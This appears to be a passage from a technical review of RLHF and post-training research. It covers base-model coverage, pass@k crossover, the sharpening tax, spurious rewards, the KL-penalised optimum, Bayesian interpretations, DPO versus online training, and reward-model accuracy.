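Lin and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could replace alignment training. They gave base models a general instruction and as few as three example exchanges, written in the polite, well-organised style of an assistant. On 1,000 varied requests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had SFT, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which had SFT and RLHF. Three examples can't teach a model many facts, so nearly all the knowledge in these answers must have come from pre-training. However, the chat models date from 2023, and developers have since put far more computation into training after pre-training.

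Yang and colleagues used a similar idea to study the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, but whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these insertions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations the base model already contains.

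Part of that drop might have happened anyway, because the small model inserted text only where the base model was unusually uncertain, and uncertainty would tend to fall after such a point. But inserting text doesn't by itself lower the branching factor, since random tokens raised it in another of Yang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could measure how much the assistant style matters by inserting, at the same positions, ordinary words that don't sound like an assistant.

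Yang and colleagues' exam results show more clearly what alignment added. With five worked examples in the prompt and cautious sampling, the base Llama-3-70B answered 78.0% of science and mathematics questions correctly, and the aligned version answered 78.5%. When they sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, the base model fell to 63.5% and the aligned model only to 75.9%. In this pair, alignment hardly changed what the model could answer but made it much less likely to sample a bad continuation. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 fit this explanation less well, because the aligned model scored 9 percentage points higher even with cautious sampling.

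### Best-of-16 sampling and diversity under RLHF

Most comparisons of chat models mix the effects of SFT and RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) separated these effects by comparing versions of LLaMA-7B before and after PPO. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. For instruction following, they used another group's models, which had been trained in much the same way.

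They also tested best-of-N sampling with 16 responses from the SFT model, which involves no training and so can only select. In summarization, best-of-16 scored higher than RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations, and RLHF scored higher than the SFT model. Selecting from a small number of samples was therefore enough to match PPO's improvement. In instruction following, RLHF did better than best-of-16 on all the test sets, though selecting from more responses might have closed that gap.

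To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both word sequences and meaning. A third measure, how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike under RLHF. Best-of-16 didn't have this effect on wording or meaning, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain it.

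In Kirk and colleagues' tests, a stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and diversity, although it might be expected to preserve diversity. That trend must reverse at some point, because a strong enough penalty would leave the SFT model unchanged. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the diversity measures suit short texts and RLHF had made the answers longer.

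### How much of the lost variety was mistakes

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and this loss of variety is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing in Olmo 3 came from removing mistakes. They compared the variety among all 16 answers to a question with the variety among only the correct ones. If training had removed only mistakes, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before.

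The share of the loss that remained among correct answers depended on the task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of coding problems. These models were trained with SFT, direct preference optimization and verifiable rewards, so the percentages may not apply to RLHF with a reward model.

Stories can't be sorted into correct and incorrect answers. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, while sixteen from the finished models contained about 2.6. An automated judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Training made the typical story much better but removed most of the variety, as selection for a widely liked style would.

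### Pass@k and the point where base models overtake

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw more than $k$ answers to each problem. If $c$ of the $n$ answers are correct, the chance that a random set of $k$ includes at least one correct answer is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

They then average the result over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

A trained model can score higher than its base model at pass@1 but lower at pass@k for larger k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but the trained model can never exceed 50% with any number of attempts. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts and reaches 99.5% at 50.

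*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern repeatedly in models trained with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, it compares base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The trained models led at small k on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. As one training run progressed, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

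The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that training had made existing lines of reasoning more likely without creating new ones. PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and two other algorithms all gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on the solutions of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve, plausibly because the stronger model can supply solutions that the weaker one would never have sampled.

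Work by Karan and Du, cited by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, also supports the selection account. It shows that a base model without further training can match or beat one trained with reinforcement learning, if researchers sample from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution.

### Agent tasks and model size

Mathematics and code are common in pre-training text, so it may not be surprising that base models already contain good solutions. An agent that calls tools and reacts to the results over many steps depends on behaviour that is much rarer on web pages. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison on three agent benchmarks, using 14 pairs of openly released models with 3 to 35 billion parameters and up to 128 attempts at each task.

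The base models needed some help with formatting, so Oh and colleagues gave them a simple system prompt and accepted loosely formatted tool calls. This raised the average pass@32 of eight base models on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. With this help, the base models again did worse than the finished models at one attempt but overtook them in most settings with more attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 base model completed over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the finished version.

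Larger base models caught up with their trained versions in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 base model needed only about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter one never caught up within 128. This is probably because larger base models have more rare successes for training to eliminate. For the popular explanation of RLHF, this suggests that larger models give reinforcement learning more to select from, but that careless training can also lose more.

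Before post-training, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 88% of WebShop tasks in some attempts but not others. It solved no task every time and never solved the remaining 12%. After post-training, it solved 26% of tasks every time and never solved 44%. Training made the model reliable on many tasks it had solved only sometimes, but it also reduced coverage, because the model now failed every attempt at many others.

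Oh and colleagues summarise such changes in one number. They first measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts:

$$S(K)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(\text{pass@}K-\text{pass@}k\big)}{(K-1)\,(1-\text{pass@}1)}.$$

The sharpening tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Oh and colleagues point out that a positive tax doesn't always mean lost coverage, because a model that succeeds sooner also gains less from retrying. For example, if training raised the success rate on every task from 10% to 90%, the tax would be 0.07 even though both versions would solve practically everything within 128 attempts. The pass@k curves are therefore better evidence of lost coverage than the tax alone.

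The comparison of released models also can't show whether the loss comes from SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning, because developers don't fully disclose how they trained the models. The finished models ran without their explicit reasoning mode in the main tests and used each benchmark's standard interface instead of the more forgiving one. These conditions, more than a lost ability, may explain why the models never solved some of the tasks.

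A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two games with automatic rewards, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the grid game FrozenLake. In one version, they raised the sampling temperature for tasks the model kept failing and lowered it for tasks it usually solved. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | FrozenLake, 1 attempt | FrozenLake, 128 attempts |
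|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| PPO with adjusted temperature | 61.1% | 69.7% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

Here reinforcement learning itself clearly reduced coverage. Adjusting the temperature prevented about two-thirds of the loss in Sokoban and two-fifths in FrozenLake, and also improved accuracy. Much of the loss therefore comes from how training samples responses, and is not necessary for higher accuracy. In translation, Kiegeland and Kreutzer got worse results from a higher temperature in a new domain, but they applied it to every sentence, including those the model already translated well.

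### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model can solve a problem, because the model may have guessed, and repeated sampling makes a lucky guess more likely. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of finding the right answer in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would succeed 99% of the time. A base model that spreads its answers widely benefits more from lucky guesses than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

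Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such grade-school problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck was evidently not the main source of these successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

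Wen, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a success only when the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even at large k. So the crossover on hard mathematics depends partly on what counts as a solution. The crossover is harder to dismiss in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and in agent tasks, where Oh and colleagues chose benchmarks that check intermediate actions.

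### When a rare success counts as an ability

Even when the reasoning is sound, most people couldn't use a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, because someone has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that automatically, but a person who asks for medical advice usually can't. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even tokens chosen uniformly at random would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. A claim that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts.

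Karouzos and colleagues' results on grade-school mathematics show how different the two measures can be. All their models, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of problems at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model was right 56% of the time and the finished reasoning model 93%. Training barely changed the share of problems the model could solve within 16 attempts, but it made a correct answer much more likely for someone who asks only once.

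Majority voting, which here takes the most common of 16 answers, is one way to use repeated attempts without a checker. It raised the base model's accuracy on these problems by 24 percentage points, but the base model was still much less accurate than the reasoning model was on one attempt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, majority voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

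Rare successes also make training harder. Qu points out that the model already contains both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000, but by the bound that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved, the second could need up to about 20,000 times as many reward queries. Describing the second as mere selection leaves out almost all of that difficulty.

### Evidence that training can add abilities

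Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had fairly short training runs on a narrow range of problems. Oh and colleagues list opposing results, including *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model, the remedy that Huang and colleagues' analysis supports. The trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of k and solved some kinds of task that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

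The gains at large k were greatest where the starting model was weakest, and coverage did not grow on some mathematics problems that the model already handled well. This fits the idea that a model strong in a subject has little left to discover there and can lose some of the variety in its answers. The starting model had learned from a stronger model's solutions through distillation, so *ProRL* doesn't show what long training would do to a purely pre-trained model. A starting model that failed every attempt may still have had a very small chance of success, which a long run has more opportunities to find.

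Controlled experiments can show more precisely what a model knew before training with reinforcement learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models separate functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). According to Qu's summary, reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. In Qu's own version, two of three small models learned nothing when they had seen no combined examples. The two studies are compatible if Yuan and colleagues' models occasionally produced a correct combination by chance during training, which would have given the algorithm something to reinforce.

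Qu's other results contradict the simplest form of the selection account. After fine-tuning on both operations and 100 combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18% of test problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to 48%. For a Qwen2.5 model that had practised one operation and 300 combinations, the figure rose from 9% to 55%. The models solved more problems because they learned a procedure from their successes on some training problems that also worked on other problems, which could not have happened if training had only sharpened each problem's answers separately.

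The gains looked more like sharpening when the model started out strong. Qwen3-1.7B with 300 combined examples already solved 89% of problems within 64 attempts, and training raised that to 100%, less than half the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on which complete solutions and separate skills the model already has. Bansal and colleagues' work on early pre-training checkpoints is consistent with this view. Qu reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to those checkpoints could raise pass@k at large k, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to sharpen.

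These experiments use artificial tasks in which one procedure solves every problem, and transfer between ordinary requests is probably weaker. But they show that selecting among small steps a model already knows can produce whole solutions that are new to it. A model that can already carry a digit and check a sum may learn to do both in a long calculation it has never completed. Whether that counts as selection or as a new ability depends on whether one describes the steps or the whole solution. Oh and colleagues also note Lambert's view that the selection account may suit light training recipes better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning of frontier developers, whose base models are rarely available for comparison.

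### Random and wrong rewards

The most striking support for selection comes from training with rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, and assigning rewards at random by 21.4. These gains are far larger than the one Choshen and colleagues obtained in translation with a constant reward.

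The effect depended heavily on the model family, and the same uninformative rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues traced the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in computer code, even when it cannot run the code. About 65% of its answers used code before training and more than 90% did afterwards, and the answers with code were more accurate. A reward that merely strengthened existing habits would therefore improve Qwen2.5-Math's score, but it might strengthen a useless habit in another model.

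Random rewards should cancel out on average, so the algorithm itself must have reinforced the common habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which allows larger absolute changes in the probability of common tokens than of rare ones, as Qi and colleagues also found. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Rewards for incorrect answers need a further explanation because they depend on the response. A response with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning, and rewarding it may strengthen that reasoning.

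Later work identified memorisation as another cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the same 500 problems, and it completed more than half of them word for word. It had evidently seen many of the problems during pre-training, so training it with rewards might have improved its score partly by making it more likely to recall known answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random or incorrect ones did not.

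Uninformative rewards can therefore bring out a useful habit or a memorised answer, but there is little evidence that they can teach a model to solve unfamiliar problems. The finding also weakens any study that infers learning from a higher benchmark score alone, especially one that tests only Qwen models. In RLHF, a run with shuffled reward-model scores would be a simple control. If that run improved people's ratings almost as much as a run with the real scores, little of the gain would come from what the reward model had learned about their preferences.

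## Explanations based on the training objective and the reward model

RLHF selects among the responses a model already writes, using a rule that comes from the training objective and the reward model. Several explanations of RLHF's success start from this rule rather than from the small number of outputs that pre-training leaves likely.

### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

Written as a sum over the responses to a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

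$$F(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To find the policy that maximises it, multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^\star(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Rearranging this definition gives

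$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z.$$

When this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$F(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^\star$ is the only optimum.

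Pre-training enters this formula through the reference probability, which the reward can only multiply. The size of the multiplier depends heavily on $\beta$. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds against the other increase by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> at InstructGPT's value of 0.02.

### What the objective permits and what training can find

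Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and the best one is extremely rare. The table shows the optimum for two values of $\beta$.

| Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.400 | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.389 | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.211 | 0.005 |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 5 | 8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 0.995 |

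At $\beta=1$, the rarest response becomes 85 times more likely but would still appear only about once in 12 billion attempts. At $\beta=0.1$, it has 99.5% of the probability. It overtakes the next-best response when $\beta$ falls to about 0.12, where its three-point reward lead exactly offsets its lower reference probability.

Training at $\beta=0.1$ would almost certainly miss this optimum, because a million samples from the reference model would have only a one-in-a-million chance of including the best response. Unless learning from other responses also raised the best response's probability, training would move nearly all the probability to the third response. The penalised objective would then be 1.70, compared with 2.24 at the true optimum, and no one could detect the difference from the samples. The penalty also does not guarantee that a response stays likely enough to be sampled, since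 Huang and colleagues' coverage collapse can happen even when the best response starts out common.

A limited search can also be useful. InstructGPT's penalty, with a $\beta$ of 0.02, is too weak to rule out nonsense strings that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. If such a string scored three points above every sensible response, it would take almost all the probability at the optimum, even if its reference probability were 10<sup>−60</sup>. These strings stay out of the trained model at least partly because training never samples them.

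### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as the result of a Bayesian update. Such an update starts from a prior, which assigns each possibility a probability before the evidence arrives, and multiplies that probability by how well the possibility fits the evidence. Here the reference model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ measures the fit. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, the multiplier is that probability. The optimum is then the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

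Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is essential. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model is perfect and training explores every possible text. They call this distribution collapse. They also cite Generative Distributional Control, a method that moves a model towards a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. It gets results comparable to KL-penalised training, whereas maximising reward without a penalty makes text less fluent and varied. They conclude that RLHF works because it approximates a sensible target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward.

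The Bayesian account separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. Rejection sampling is one way to do so without further training. In the four-response example, a program could draw from the reference model and accept each response with probability $e^{(r-5)/\beta}$. The accepted responses would follow the optimum exactly. The program would need about 85 draws for each accepted response at $\beta=1$, but about a trillion at $\beta=0.1$. The formula describes both targets equally well, and only the search account explains why the target at $\beta=0.1$ is impractical.

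The two accounts are therefore compatible, but they lead to different predictions. If the Bayesian account describes real training, any method that uses the same reference model, reward and $\beta$ should produce the same distribution of responses. Under the narrow-search account, the result also depends on how many samples training draws. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world, training with the same starting model and reward failed with a small sampling budget and succeeded with a larger one, although that reward came from an automatic check.

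Evidence on diversity also fits the Bayesian account poorly. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty explains how RLHF preserves a model's variety, and a larger $\beta$ moves the optimum closer to the reference model. But when Kirk and colleagues trained summarization models, they found less diversity with a stronger penalty. Their models may not have reached the optimum. If so, the formula poorly predicts what a training run of ordinary length produces.

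Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula does produce this relationship in one simple case. If the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum for any $\beta$ has an average reward higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so

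$$\text{gain in reward}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This would explain the experiments only if the policy at each point in training resembled the optimum for some larger $\beta$, and the theory gives no reason to expect that it would.

### Objections to the Bayesian account

One objection is that collapse onto the best response is often desirable, because someone who asks for one answer wants the best one, not a random draw from several good ones. Where variety matters, as when a user requests ten story ideas, a reward for variety would encourage it more directly than keeping the model close to web text. Korbak and colleagues reply in part that a full distribution also shows how uncertain a model is, and that methods such as majority voting can use the distribution to find better answers.

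There is more reason to stay close to the reference model when the reward is unreliable. If people can't judge a complex answer well, the highest-scoring text may be text that fools them. A model whose output still resembles human writing has had less opportunity to exploit such errors. This argument treats the penalty for moving away from the reference model as protection against a bad reward model, and it does not need Bayes' rule.

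It is also unclear how much the explicit penalty matters. PPO already limits each update, and a short run can't move a model far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that adding a penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. It cites experiments in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not improve true reward. The formal Bayesian result probably doesn't cover training that relies on early stopping, though it may still roughly describe such training. If early stopping works as well as a penalty, how far the model moves matters much more in practice than the exact shape of the theoretical optimum.

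### Why direct training on preferences should work as well

The formula for the optimum also implies a way to train without reinforcement learning. Any language model can be treated as the optimum for some reward, which the rearranged formula gives as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels, and the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

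$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions RLHF and DPO reach the same result. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions. Fitting a reward model means finding the function in that set that best predicts the preferences. DPO finds the same function, written as a ratio of probabilities, and the reinforcement learning step in RLHF only converts that function into a language model. RLHF also has no extra information about what people want, because both methods learn from the same comparisons and the responses a model samples during training contain no new human judgements.

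In practice, DPO can differ from RLHF because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, notes that the derivation of DPO drops a constraint, so DPO allows every solution that RLHF allows and more. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and never writes C, and people prefer A to B. Under RLHF's objective, C's probability stays at zero because the reward can only multiply its reference probability. Under DPO, a policy that gives A 10%, B almost nothing and C 90% fits the comparison almost perfectly because it makes A far more likely than B. The reference model in RLHF therefore rules out strange responses that no one has compared, while DPO has much weaker protection against them.

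### Judging as an easier task than writing

Online methods, which train on the model's own new responses, often do better in practice than offline methods such as ordinary DPO, which train on a fixed set of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss for both kinds of training so that only the data differed. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the original human comparisons ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair.

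GPT-4o rated the online version clearly better, although both versions used the same starting model, settings and human data and took the same number of steps. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when Swamy and colleagues used less preference data. They sampled the 25 summaries at a temperature of 0.1, so the summaries stayed close to the model's most likely one. Even that small range contained differences the model could usefully learn from, which fits the view that RLHF doesn't need a wide search.

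The narrow-search account explains why sampling from the model is feasible, but not why it should beat direct training on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested several possible reasons. If redundant samples made optimisation easier, more of them should have helped further, but nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts barely improved the results. Weak regularisation towards the reference model might hurt offline DPO, but the online and offline versions used the same regulariser. Online training also improved an offline DPO model when one model generated all the compared responses and GPT-4o labelled them, so the advantage didn't depend on the variety of the human data.

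They favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that judging a response is easier than writing a good one. For example, a fairly simple rule such as "covers the main point without extra detail" might predict most preferences between summaries, but writing a summary that follows the rule requires a suitable choice at every token. If training finds simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can learn the rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning can then train the language model to follow it.

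Swamy and colleagues describe this as shrinking the set of policies that training has to consider. Many policies fit a limited set of comparisons, including some that merely copy phrases from preferred summaries, but far fewer are the best policy for some simple reward model. This narrowing is separate from that of pre-training, which makes some responses much more likely than others. A simple reward model rules out many of the ways in which training could change those probabilities.

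If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, which involve so few choices that writing them should be about as simple as judging them. Online training improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. In a second test, they used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human-written one, and anyone who knows it could write it out. Online training brought no improvement, even though the model could still improve, as an extra round of offline training helped slightly.

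Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. A two-word summary has far fewer plausible versions than a longer one, so the fixed dataset probably covers most of what the model might write, and new samples would add little. ROUGE-L is also hard for a reward model to predict when it has never seen the post's human summary, and under almost any theory, online training should help less when the scores are inaccurate. A stronger test would make judging harder while keeping response length and reward model accuracy the same.

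Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the language model. This supports the view that judging summaries is fairly simple. Judging a long mathematical argument may be less simple, because checking each step can take considerable skill.

### Why a separate reward model judges better

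A reward model usually predicts preferences more accurately than the implied reward of a DPO model trained on the same comparisons. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the generation–verification gap does not fully explain this difference, even though a DPO model has to learn to judge responses through the same probabilities that it uses to write them. The paper proves that a language model's implied reward can separate good responses from bad ones by a margin $\delta$ even if the model's probability of writing a good response rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, a good response that started at a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> could stay below about 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>.

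They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. After Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, its implied reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, a slightly better result than a separate reward model achieved. Yet Pythia-1B never wrote a correct route, even for networks in its training data. A model can therefore learn to recognise good answers without being able to produce them, so an accurate reward does not remove the need for coverage.

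Razin and colleagues argue that implied rewards are usually less accurate than separate reward models because they depend more on exact wording. A separate reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of a response, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implied reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising them for one wording can lower them for another with the same meaning. In one experiment, models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds of reward were always right on the original wordings, but on paraphrases the separate reward models were still always right, while the implied rewards were right about 2% of the time.

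That test used four agreeing and four disagreeing responses, so it exaggerates the problem. In tests with a large dataset of chat preferences and six models, separate reward models were still usually more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but implied rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code.

These results suggest that pre-training also matters for the reward model. Developers normally build the reward model from a pre-trained language model, whose representations let it score two wordings of the same idea similarly. Even if a pre-trained policy gave good responses high probability, it would learn little from a reward model that recognised only the exact phrases it had seen.

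If the main advantage of online training is a better judge, an offline method should also improve by using that judge. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and a large reward model in place of human judges. Three rounds of online DPO beat ordinary DPO for Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A separate preference model was also more accurate than the implied reward on newly generated responses.

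Zhang and colleagues' method keeps the original pairs of responses but adds a preference model's estimate of how strongly people would prefer one to the other. Unlike ordinary labels, these estimates distinguish a 55% preference from a 95% preference. In chat evaluations, the method performed about as well as online DPO and took about 42% less training time. Much of the benefit of online training may therefore come from a separate model's judgments rather than from new responses. However, they trained the preference model from helper language models, which may have contributed knowledge that the policy lacked.

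### Learning from the model's own outputs

Chaudhari and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to exploration. In RLHF, the model writes its own responses and learns from both good and bad ones, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns only from good responses that someone else wrote. They argue that this makes each RLHF update more informative and helps the model generalise. They support this by comparing the two update formulas, not with an experiment, and add that the benefits depend on an accurate reward model. They also expect reward models to need less data than policies, so their account overlaps with that of Swamy and colleagues.

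Exploration and learning from bad responses are separate advantages. DPO learns from bad responses but doesn't explore, since its rejected responses come from a fixed dataset. Comparing DPO with online methods therefore tests whether exploration helps, while comparing it with supervised fine-tuning gives some evidence about whether learning from bad responses helps.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, made both comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B. They used human preferences from the Helpful and Harmless dialogues and AI-generated preferences from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each model's responses to those of the supervised fine-tuned model that training started from.

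| Method | Helpful and Harmless | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 68.9% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.5% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 74.2% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 78.4% |

Neither online nor offline training was consistently better, leaving aside Ultra-DPO, which combines the two. Two variants of DPO did slightly worse with online training on the first dataset and about two points better on the second. The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement with Swamy and colleagues. A separate reward model scored online DPO above offline DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data, though its scores for online DPO varied widely between runs. The two studies also used different starting models and tasks, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

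Longer training favoured the online method. As He and colleagues let a model trained with offline DPO move further from its starting point, it kept getting better at predicting held-out human preferences, but its own responses improved only up to a point and then got worse. A GRPO model trained with a reward model did not show this decline over the range they tested, although DPO was better while both models were still close to the start. The exploration account would predict this pattern, because fixed comparisons are informative while the model still writes responses similar to those compared but become less relevant as it changes, whereas online training scores whatever the model now writes.

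However, new responses help only to the extent that the reward model scores them accurately. When He and colleagues trained models using online methods with weaker penalties, the models eventually disagreed with held-out human preferences more often than they agreed. At that point, exploration was mostly producing responses that the reward model scored incorrectly.

Ultra-DPO adds a term to ordinary DPO that uses the model's own responses, scored with the model's implied reward, so it needs no separate judge. It beat offline DPO by 3.5 percentage points on the Helpful and Harmless data. This suggests that a separate, simpler reward model isn't the only source of online training's benefits. But the added term favours responses that DPO has already made more likely, so part of the gain may be a form of sharpening. When He and colleagues made the penalty on this term very weak, the model moved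 quickly away from its starting point and its responses got worse.

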